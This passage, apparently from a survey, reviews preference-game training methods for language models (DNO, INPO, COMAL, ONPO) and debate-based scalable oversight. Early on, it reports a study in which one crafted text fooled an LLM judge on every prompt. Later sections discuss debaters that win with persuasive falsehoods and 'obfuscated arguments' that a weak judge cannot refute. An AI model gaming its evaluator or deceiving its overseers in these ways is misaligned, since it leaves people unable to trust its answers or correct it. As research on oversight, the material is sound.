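Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, review the problems with language-model judges, which are sensitive to the order of the two answers and prefer text that resembles their own. Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge favours student models trained on data from a related model. The bias score averaged about 24% when the judge itself had generated the data and 3–9% when a model from the same family had. Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote one piece of text designed to fool the judge and submitted it as the answer to every prompt, achieving a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

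### An independent test of DNO

Tsai and colleagues also rebuilt the practical version of DNO from its description. In the second half of 2024, they used it to train two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher. They split about 64,000 prompts evenly across three rounds, with five samples and one GPT-4o answer per prompt. A full run took 35 to 45 hours on four GPUs and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o and average answer length in characters.

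| | Llama: win rate | Llama: length | Mistral: win rate | Mistral: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 2,424 |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 5,365 |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |
| DPO on a fixed data set | 37.0% | 2,173 | 7.1% | 1,465 |
| Larger model of the same family | 41.4% | 1,873 | 23.1% | 1,464 |

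The trained Llama model scored above a version almost nine times its size. But by the last round, Llama's answers were 69% longer than before training, and Mistral's were more than five times as long. About 5% of Llama's answers reached or nearly reached the maximum length.

GPT-4o wrote the gold answers, scored the candidates, supplied the opposing answers in the test and judged the result, so some of the improvement may come from the models sounding more like GPT-4o. As a partial check, a larger open model from each student's own family did the scoring instead, and Llama kept 62% of its gain and Mistral 82%. GPT-4o was still the judge, so this does not remove the bias from the test.

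In a separate set of runs on Llama, Tsai and colleagues removed parts of the method.

| Version | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No gold answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Gold answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which the gold answer won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

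The version in which the gold answer always wins follows a rule like SPIN's. By the third round, the teacher rated Llama's answers slightly above its own on average, so the rule counted many answers as losers even though the teacher had scored them higher. The version without earlier pairs started from a different checkpoint and scored 9.9 points lower than a matched run. Other choices mattered less: taking one, three, five or seven samples per prompt changed the length-controlled rate by at most 2.1 points, and changing the required score gap changed it by at most 2.4.

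The full method's lead of six to nine points depends on length control, because most of the raw win rates are nearly equal. Length control is meant to discount long answers, but it raised the score of the version with the longest answers and lowered the scores of the other four. Nobody has checked how well it works for answers this long.

Each figure comes from a single training run. The full method scored 45.3% in the main experiment and 43.9% here. Another run with the same required gap, but different scripts and a limit on training steps, scored 37.7%. These differences are as large as some of the effects in the table.

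### Game theory, fresh samples or a stronger teacher

Each preference-game method above combines a game-derived loss, fresh samples from the current model, and feedback from another model. The samples and feedback would help even without game theory, and they probably account for most of the gains on chat benchmarks.

SPPO trained Mistral 7B on 60,000 prompts with PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, and without help from GPT-4. According to *S-SPPO* (2026), a later variant, each of the three rounds used a different third of the prompts and five samples per prompt. The trained model reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 26.4% for Snorkel's Mistral model, which was trained with DPO and the same PairRM. The raw win rates were closer, at 31.0% and 30.2%. Letting PairRM choose the best of 16 answers from the Snorkel model raised its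 length-controlled rate to 30.0%, a bigger improvement than the difference between the two models.

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* reports a score of 38.8% for a model trained from Llama 3 8B. According to Tsai and colleagues, SimPO, a relative of DPO that involves no game, reached 44.7% from the same starting model. The training details differ, so this is not a controlled test of the two losses, but it shows that a high score does not require an equilibrium method.

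The case is weaker still for DNO, because its practical loss is the DPO loss. The teacher also gives each response a single grade, so the training pairs for a prompt follow a ranking and can never form a cycle. A reward model could therefore represent them perfectly. The stronger teacher clearly contributes, since the full method finished 12.2 points above the untrained Llama model with gold answers and 5.3 points above it without them, although GPT-4o still did the scoring in both runs. Sharma and colleagues (2024) had found that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback came from using a weaker teacher for fine-tuning than for feedback, and that simply fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers beat the pipelines they studied. Tsai and colleagues did not run the corresponding test with GPT-4o's answers.

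Tsai and colleagues also cite work by Tang and colleagues (2024) that compared training on fresh samples with training on fixed data. Fresh samples worked better, most likely because the model learned from its own current answers; better or more varied data did not fully explain the advantage. Online DPO also trains the model on its own current answers, and in the summarisation study by Calandriello and colleagues it did about as well as Nash-MD, with a win rate of 52.0% (standard deviation 4.1 points).

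The same study contains the best evidence that the loss matters. Online IPO and online DPO both learned from fresh samples and a preference model, and online IPO won 60.8% of the comparisons, a substantial margin, though from one task and one small model. Richer preference models may also help. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) ran SPPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model and with a model that can represent cyclic preferences, and the second gave consistently higher raw win rates. Raw win rates also favor longer responses, so length could explain part of that difference.

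The preference game is most promising when preferences are cyclic, but the large chat experiments did not test that case. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study. They also did not evaluate the uniform mixture of policies from all rounds, which is the only policy that DNO's equilibrium theorem covers.

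## Nash training with stronger convergence guarantees, 2024–2026

A Nash policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, but none of the first Nash training methods for language models is proven to produce one as a single model. The guarantees for SPO, SPPO and DNO cover the average of all the policies from training, although developers use only one of them. Nash-MD and online IPO are designed to find a single policy, but it is the equilibrium of the regularised game instead of the original one.

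A policy at the regularised equilibrium can lose to a rival more than half the time. In the penalised game, no rival scores more than one half against the equilibrium policy $\pi_\tau$. Moving the penalties to the other side gives

$$P(\pi \succ \pi_\tau) \;\le\; \tfrac12 + \tau\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\tau \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, a rival whose divergence from the reference policy is larger by 2 could therefore win up to 70% of comparisons.

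*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small game. People prefer $y_b$ to $y_a$ and $y_c$ to $y_b$ 90% of the time, and $y_a$ to $y_c$ 80% of the time. The Nash policy assigns $y_a$, $y_b$ and $y_c$ probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. If the reference policy assigns them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and $\tau = 0.1$, the regularised equilibrium assigns them 0.275, 0.280 and 0.445. A policy that always answers $y_c$ beats this equilibrium policy 52.9% of the time.

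### INPO

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced INPO, which still aims for the regularised equilibrium. Its main contribution is a practical one, a loss that needs only individual comparisons. Later methods use INPO as a building block.

INPO starts from the mirror descent update for the penalised game. With step size $\eta$, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)} .$$

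The INPO paper writes the step size as $1/\eta$. Apart from a rescaled step size, INPO's update is magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet. It is also close to Nash-MD, which uses the same blend of current and reference policies but measures win rates against that blend. INPO measures them against the current policy, so developers don't have to sample from a mixture of two models.

The update still contains $P(y \succ \pi_t)$, the win rate of each response against the current policy. Estimating one such win rate to within 0.1 takes about 100 comparisons. To avoid this, INPO works with pairs of responses. Let

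$$h(y,y') = \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - (1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_t(y')} - \eta\tau \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')} .$$

For the exact update, $h(y,y')$ equals $\eta\,[P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y' \succ \pi_t)]$ for every pair. A developer who knew the win rates could fit the policy by least squares to that target. INPO instead draws two responses from the current policy, has a preference model pick a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, and minimises

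$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(h(y_w,y_l) - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big)^2\Big].$$

Both losses have the same minimum. Let $p(y) = P(y \succ \pi_t)$ and $h(y,y') = f(y) - f(y')$, where $f$ collects the terms for one response. The average of $h^2$ is the same in both losses, so the minimum can differ only if the terms linear in $h$ differ. The linear term in the win-rate loss is $-2\eta$ times the average of $[f(y)-f(y')][p(y)-p(y')]$. This average equals $\mathbb{E}[f(y)(2p(y)-1)]$, because the two responses are independent and $p$ averages one half. The linear term in the sampled loss is $-\eta$ times the average of $h(y_w,y_l)$. Averaging over which response wins gives $[f(y)-f(y')][2P(y \succ y')-1]$, and averaging over both responses then gives $2\,\mathbb{E}[f(y)(2p(y)-1)]$, so the two linear terms are equal.

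Suppose the current policy produces each of two responses half the time and people prefer the first in 80% of comparisons. Their win rates against the policy are 0.65 and 0.35, so the exact target for $h$ is $0.3\eta$. In the sampled loss, the target is $\eta/2$ for the 80% of comparisons that the first response wins and $-\eta/2$ for the other 20%, which also averages to $0.3\eta$. If $\eta\tau = 1$, $h$ no longer depends on the current policy and the loss becomes that of IPO.

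Zhang and colleagues proved that with exact updates and shrinking step sizes, the divergence of the last policy from the regularised equilibrium is at most $32C^2/(\tau^2(T+1))$ after $T$ rounds. $C$ is the larger of 1 and $B\tau$, where $B$ bounds how far any response's log-probability moves from its value under the reference policy.

In their experiments, the model generates eight responses to each prompt, a knockout tournament of 11 comparisons picks a winner and a loser, and training uses only that pair. The sampled loss assumes two independent draws, but the best and worst of eight samples are not independent, so the proof that the two losses agree does not apply.

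### Moving the reference policy

One way to reach the original game's equilibrium is to solve the penalised game, make the solution the new reference policy and repeat, as DeepNash does in Stratego. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, and Liu and colleagues independently applied this approach to language models.

For the preference game, the proof that each repetition helps takes two lines. The solution $\pi$ of a penalised game satisfies

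$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \frac{P(y \succ \pi)}{\tau} + \text{constant}.$$

Average both sides over responses from a Nash policy $\pi^*$, do the same for $\pi$, and subtract:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{P(\pi^* \succ \pi) - \frac12}{\tau}.$$

The right side is never negative, because a Nash policy never loses more than half the time. Every repetition that changes the policy therefore brings it closer to $\pi^*$ for any $\tau$, so a developer can change the penalty during training.

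The following table applies the method to the small game above with $\tau = 0.1$, solving each penalised game exactly.

| Policy | $y_a$ | $y_b$ | $y_c$ | Divergence from Nash | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.122 | 64.0% |
| First solution | 0.275 | 0.280 | 0.445 | 0.021 | 52.9% |
| Second | 0.359 | 0.239 | 0.402 | 0.004 | 52.5% |
| Third | 0.380 | 0.258 | 0.362 | 0.001 | 50.7% |
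| Nash policy | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.364 | 0 | 50.0% |

In Liu and colleagues' simulations of this game, INPO stopped at the first solution. Iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh samples, jumped between policies that each gave a single response almost every time. SPPO and an iterative version of IPO spiralled away from the Nash policy. Only COMAL, which used INPO to solve each penalised game and updated the reference policy 200 times, converged to the Nash policy.

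COMAL's theorem also holds when the developer solves the penalised games only approximately, provided that the error at the $t$-th reference policy shrinks in proportion to $1/t^4$. It gives no rate of convergence to the original game's equilibrium. A separate result shows that, for a fixed reference policy, the divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks exponentially if the steps are small.

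Magnetic preference optimisation has the same theory, but its practical version makes a change that matters. During each round, the opponent is the reference policy itself, and the developer replaces both at the end of the round. The model therefore learns a penalised best response to a fixed opponent, which is not the equilibrium of the penalised game. If a round ran to completion, it would end at

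$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})/\tau},$$

which is a multiplicative-weights step of size $1/\tau$. With cyclic preferences, repeating such steps leads to the circling that the method was designed to prevent.

The method still improved Wang and colleagues' models over a few rounds. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on prompts that test safety and scored its answers with a separate model that gives harmful text a higher cost. On one set of prompts, the average cost fell from 6.37 to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 over three rounds. Training without self-play on the same number of prompts reached only −4.18. With GPT-4o as the judge, the third model beat the starting model in 79.5% of comparisons and lost 9.6%. Keeping the reference policy fixed gave worse results. On general benchmarks, four rounds of training raised the average score of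 a Llama 3 8B model only from 33.2 to 34.0.

### Looking ahead

Optimistic and extragradient methods also converge without a penalty, because each player responds to a prediction of the opponent's next strategy. Optimistic Nash policy optimisation (ONPO), from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, keeps an auxiliary policy $\pi'_t$ and makes two updates per round:

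$$\pi'_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi'_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi'_{t+1}(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)} .$$

The first update uses the latest win rates. The second assumes that the next round's win rates will be the same. Eliminating the auxiliary policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\,[\,2P(y \succ \pi_t) - P(y \succ \pi_{t-1})\,]},$$

which is the optimistic rule from image generation with win rates in place of gradients. If a response's win rate rises from 0.50 to 0.56, the update treats it as 0.62. Both steps use INPO's sampled loss, with $\tau = 0$ and the auxiliary policy in place of the current one.

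Zhang and colleagues proved that, with exact updates, the duality gap of ONPO's average policy is at most $4\sqrt{D}/T$ after $T$ rounds, compared with $4\sqrt{D}/\sqrt{T}$ for ordinary mirror descent. Here $D$ is the largest possible divergence from the starting policy. With three responses and a uniform starting policy, guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes about 420 rounds instead of 176,000. $D$ is much larger for text. If the starting model can write a 500-token answer in which each token has a probability of 1%, then $D$ is at least 2,300, and ONPO needs about 19,000 rounds to guarantee the same gap.

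This guarantee again concerns the average, while ONPO returns its last policy, whose convergence can be arbitrarily slow in some games.

The mirror-prox method generalises the extragradient method. For a policy that plays itself, the trial step and the real step are

$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_{t+1/2})} .$$

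For a language model, the two steps require generating and comparing two batches of responses per round, whereas ONPO reuses one batch. Liu and colleagues explain how to carry out the two steps with existing preference losses but did not test this on language models. They also cite two 2025 papers that study such methods for alignment: *Extragradient Preference Optimization* by Zhou, Fazel and Du, and a paper by Tiapkin and colleagues on a mirror-prox method.

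The next table compares the guarantees. All of them assume exact updates to a table of probabilities, except that COMAL's allows small errors.

| Method | Update | Equilibrium | Proved rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Mirror descent with a fixed reference | Regularised | Divergence of last policy falls as $1/T$ | Limited change in any response's log-probability |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | Mirror descent with a moving reference | Original | Exponential for each reference, none given overall | Small steps, rounds long enough |
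| COMAL | Solve each penalised game, then move the reference | Original | Exponential for each reference, none given overall | Some equilibrium uses every available response |
| ONPO | Optimistic mirror descent, no penalty | Original | Gap of average policy falls as $1/T$ | Step size of at most 1/2 |
| Mirror-prox | Trial step, then real step | Original | Gap of average policy falls as $1/T$ | Small steps |

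### Results against iterative DPO

The INPO and ONPO papers both compare their methods with iterative DPO, a natural baseline because it also trains on fresh samples but has no equilibrium guarantee. The table below gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and raw win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions. GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks, and a preference model supplied the training comparisons.

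| Method and starting model | AlpacaEval: iterative DPO | AlpacaEval: method | Arena-Hard: iterative DPO | Arena-Hard: method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO, Llama 3 8B (fine-tuned only) | 28.5% | 42.6% | 29.6% | 37.8% |
| INPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct | 35.4% | 41.8% | 37.1% | 42.5% |
| ONPO, Llama 3 8B (fine-tuned only) | 28.3% | 48.6% | 31.9% | 36.4% |
| ONPO, Mistral 7B Instruct | 32.0% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 29.7% |

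The margins range from 4.5 to 20.3 points, but cyclic preferences do not explain most of them. Zhang and colleagues also ran INPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model, which rules out cycles, and it still beat iterative DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard. One possible reason is the loss, since INPO sets a finite target for each shift while DPO's loss keeps falling as the shift grows. Another is tuning, since the researchers tried five step sizes for INPO but took their implementation of iterative DPO from earlier work.

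ONPO's lead over INPO is less certain. Starting from the Llama model, ONPO scored 4.4 points higher than INPO on AlpacaEval but 0.6 lower on Arena-Hard. The two papers used the same starting model and preference model, yet SPPO scored 32.8% on AlpacaEval in the first and 38.5% in the second. That 5.7-point gap is larger than ONPO's lead. ONPO also fits two policies to every batch, so some of its advantage may come from extra training. The evidence is stronger with Mistral, where ONPO beat INPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval and 4.4 on Arena-Hard.

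### COMAL on language models

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for 18 iterations. Each run took about 100 hours on eight GPUs. COMAL used INPO for the updates and moved its reference policy after every six iterations. The judge was the same preference model that supplied the training comparisons, which suits a test of whether a method solves the game it was given. These are COMAL's win rates against the best checkpoint of each iterative rival and against one round of DPO:

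| Opponent | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO | 60.2% | 56.9% |
| INPO | 64.2% | 57.9% |
| DPO, one round | 78.6% | 79.5% |

In the Llama runs, COMAL also changed its penalty partway through, using a light one for six iterations and one 50 times as strong for the rest. Iterative IPO and INPO got rapidly worse after six iterations with the light penalty, and with the strong one they stayed stable but improved less. Neither was run with COMAL's schedule, so the Llama results do not separate the effect of moving the reference from the effect of changing the penalty. The penalty stayed the same throughout the Qwen runs, so COMAL's smaller lead there is better evidence that moving the reference helps.

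Most of COMAL's advantage disappears when GPT-4 is the judge and the opponents are fixed. With Llama, COMAL scored 53.5% on AlpacaEval and iterative IPO scored 50.6%, but COMAL scored slightly lower than iterative IPO on AlpacaEval with Qwen and on Arena-Hard with both models. In another experiment using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and up to 42 iterations, COMAL's best checkpoint won 51.3% of comparisons with INPO's best, which is too close to 50% to show a difference with about 800 prompts. COMAL's final checkpoint won 56.8% of comparisons with INPO's final one, because INPO had declined by then.

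The larger experiments also contained no cycles. To imitate disagreement among people, the preference model averaged the probabilities from two Bradley–Terry reward models with equal weight. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the two models' score differences between a pair of responses. The first response has the majority when

$$\tfrac12\sigma(d_1) + \tfrac12\sigma(d_2) > \tfrac12 .$$

Since $1 - \sigma(d_2) = \sigma(-d_2)$, this is the same as $\sigma(d_1) > \sigma(-d_2)$, or $d_1 + d_2 > 0$. The majority therefore always prefers the response with the higher total score. Barring ties, each prompt has a Condorcet winner, and the Nash policy always gives it. RLHF without a penalty would choose the same response if its reward were the sum of the two scores. Liu and colleagues give an example where a 60–40 mixture of two reward models produces a cycle, but they trained with equal weights.

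### How far the proofs apply to large networks

COMAL's theorem assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. This is a strong condition for text, although Liu and colleagues call it mild. A Nash policy uses only responses that win exactly half the time against it, while a language model gives some probability to any string of tokens, including nonsense that loses almost every comparison. The condition also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner and no ties, as in their larger experiments. Without the condition, the calculation above still shows that each exact solution gets closer to every Nash policy, but their proof that the sequence converges to one no longer holds.

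The step sizes are also far outside the range the theorems cover. The exponential rate for a fixed reference requires $\eta \le \tau/(\tau^2 + \tfrac12)$. Most COMAL runs used $\eta = 500$ and $\tau \approx 0.0007$, for which the limit is about 0.0013. ONPO's theorem requires a step size of at most 1/2, but its Mistral experiments used 67 to 200. For two responses with win rates of 60% and 50%, an exact step of size 200 would multiply the odds of the first by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

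Exact updates of that size would not converge in the small game. With $\eta = 500$ and $\tau = 0.0007$, INPO's formula moves almost all the probability to $y_c$, then to $y_a$, then to $y_b$, and back to $y_c$. Fine-tuning presumably avoids such jumps because one or a few passes over the data at a low learning rate make only a small part of the exact update. If so, the stability of the trained models depends heavily on when each round of training stops, which none of the theorems describe.

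Zhang and colleagues also ran only three rounds, while their bound, with $\tau \approx 0.0017$, guarantees a divergence of at most 1 only after at least 11.5 million. A worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic, as it was for CFR in poker, but poker researchers could check the result by computing exploitability. The tests of these language models used fixed opponents or benchmarks. A more direct check would be to train an adversary against the final policy, as researchers did with KataGo, and judge it with the same preference model used in training. If the adversary won 60% of the time, the policy would be at least 10 points short of the 50% win rate that a Nash policy guarantees.

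Reaching the original equilibrium may not be better for users, because the game's payoffs come from an imperfect preference model and the KL penalty guards against its errors. In INPO's experiments, removing the pull towards the fixed reference lowered the AlpacaEval score from 42.6% to 41.6% with the preference model and from 37.6% to 35.4% with the reward model. But COMAL's moving reference did little harm to general abilities. On six standard tests of Llama, the largest drop was 3.1 points, on a set of reasoning problems where one round of DPO caused a drop of 15.4 points.

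### Conversations and released models

The methods described so far compare single answers, but a chatbot's reply also affects the rest of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues outline a version of ONPO in which people compare only the final states of two conversations. Each reply's reward is the probability that the conversation it leads to will end better than one from the current policy. Estimating that probability requires predicting the rest of the conversation, and Zhang and colleagues left the implementation for later work. Pásztor and colleagues' *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the simultaneous game with one in which the players move in sequence.

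The closest link between this work and a released model is an analogy with DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation, which compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt, and replaced the reference policy every 400 steps. Liu and colleagues note that this procedure resembles COMAL and would become a method for the preference game if it used win rates as rewards.

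The resemblance does not make R1 an example of Nash training. When each response has a fixed reward, every exact round multiplies its probability by $e^{r(y)/\tau}$ before rescaling. After $k$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the starting policy. This is the RLHF optimum with the penalty divided by $k$, so moving the reference only weakens the penalty. In a preference game with cycles, each win rate changes with the policy, and moving the reference can lead to a mixture that no fixed reward would produce.

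## Debate and prover–verifier training, 2018–2026

In the preference game, a judge picks the better of two answers. Most people can do this for letters of condolence, but someone without medical training may be unable to tell which of two diagnoses is right. Debate keeps the zero-sum contest and adds arguments. Two copies of a model defend their answers before a weaker judge, who may be able to follow the arguments even if they couldn't find the answer alone. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models this way by self-play, hoping that honest argument would be the equilibrium.

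### The debate game

In debate, two players see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each player tries to maximise its probability of winning. After training, users need only the opening answer.

In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to compare the two places in full, because the players narrow the debate to the one point that decides it.

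The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, every false statement gives the opponent a winning reply. Irving and colleagues hope that both players will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, and that self-play can find one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questions whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

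The second doubt is serious because the judge determines the payoffs. If a false argument convinces the judge and no reply can change the judge's mind, making that argument is a winning strategy. Self-play will then find that strategy more reliably as it gets closer to equilibrium.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Suppose Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no", and let $H$ be the judge's verdict on question $q$ after the statements $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$ With best play, Alice wins exactly when

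$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1 .$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. By a standard theorem, questions of this form cover all of PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the question, however long it takes. The judge needs only polynomial time. Without debaters, such a judge could answer only questions that are easy to solve, and with a single helper, only those whose answers are easy to check.

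For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 and has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check Alice's additions and do one easy test of whether that number is prime.

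Bob can win only if he knows which half contains the error. For a range of numbers with hundreds of digits, no known method could find this out in a reasonable time, but the theorem assumes optimal play however much computation that takes. Under the theorem, the designer can also choose a judge that suits the problem, whereas human judges have fixed abilities. Irving and colleagues point out that people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. Since a debate follows one line of argument, it may also rely on premises that both players accept and the judge does not.

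### An experiment with handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. An honest player claimed the true digit and a liar claimed another. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not fake. The table gives the share of images on which the judge reached the right answer.

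| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change the claim | Debate, liar commits to a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the liar won an image if any of the nine false digits fooled the judge, so the gain does not come from giving the judge only two options. Committing in advance matters because a liar who can change its claim only needs to get the judge to choose any wrong digit.

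The players were search programs that ran 10,000 simulations per move with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore suggests that honesty wins under nearly optimal play, but it does not test whether self-play would learn to be honest. The rules of evidence also affected the result. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player could not refute a false claim of "8" by showing a gap in the loop, and successful lies clustered on 8 and 9.

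### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. For example, let $x$ be the product of two unknown primes with 300 digits each, and suppose Alice claims that $x$ is prime. Bob can use the fast Miller–Rabin test to learn that she is wrong, but no known efficient method finds the factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to $\sqrt{x}$ into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true. Bob has to attack the false one but can only guess which it is, so he picks it 10% of the time. In this case the judge could run the fast test too, but most subjects have no such shortcut.

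The false claim is then easier to make than to refute, even though nobody has lied about a particular step. Alice may not know where the flaw is either.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras have proposed two replies. The first, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), limits the computation that honesty requires. The first player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the second player's is one minus that probability. For a question with a suitable debate protocol, the player who argues for the correct answer can secure the larger expected payoff within a fixed running time, whatever strategy the opponent uses. This requires a step-by-step computation that the honest player can carry out within that time and the judge can check in small pieces. The result doesn't help a model that recognises the right answer but cannot write out such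 a computation. It also shows only that a good honest strategy exists, not that self-play will find it.

Their second reply, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true, and Alice then chooses which estimate to challenge. In the factoring example, Bob can reject the main claim and still give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. If Alice doesn't know the factors, then as far as she can tell, any range she picks also has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Hiding the flaw therefore no longer protects her, because she gains nothing on average by challenging Bob's estimates.

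*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) lists the main assumptions behind this guarantee. The true claim must have an argument that ends in statements the judge can check, and the estimator must play a best response to the prover. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts hardly affect the probability of the whole. A proof in which every step is essential can easily fail this condition. With ten independent steps, lowering each step's chance of being right from 99% to 90% lowers the whole proof's chance from about 90% to about 35%.

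Guan and Hou also tried to train the two roles on questions about long stories, using Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. Larger models checked the final statements. They trained the estimator to match its probabilities to these verdicts, and used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers. Neither role improved reliably. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was usually negative.

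They conclude that the game's incentives do not turn into equilibria that models can learn, and that the failure is structural, not a matter of scale, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. The smallest prover's policy barely changed during training, and a transcript from the three-billion-parameter model contains parts of an argument that have little to do with the main claim. The debates were also shallow and included no deliberate test of obfuscation. The experiment shows that small models could not learn the game in this set-up, but not what stronger players would do.

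### Prompting models to debate

Many studies prompt existing models to debate without training them to do so. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Arnesen, Rein and Michael review two such studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy on reading questions when only the debaters could see the text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found similar results on reading questions but could not reproduce them on other kinds of task.

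Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested debate on code, logic and maths problems and found that it beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests a further problem with using weaker models in place of human judges in experiments.

Prompted debates show how well a judge evaluates arguments that no one has optimised against it. Training lets debaters learn which arguments that judge accepts, so it could make the judge either more or less accurate.

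### Training debaters by self-play

Anthropic's early attempt at debate training, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first gain from training. Two copies of Llama 3 8B debated multiple-choice questions about short stories, one defending the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted.

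The debaters first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. In self-play, the model in training wrote two alternative speeches at each turn, and the debate continued from both. The reward for each speech was the judge's average confidence in the model's side at the end of the debates that followed from it. Training then used a version of DPO that accounts for how much the two rewards differ. If one speech had a reward of 70% and the other 50%, the target probability for preferring the first was $\sigma(7 \times 0.2)$, or about 80%.

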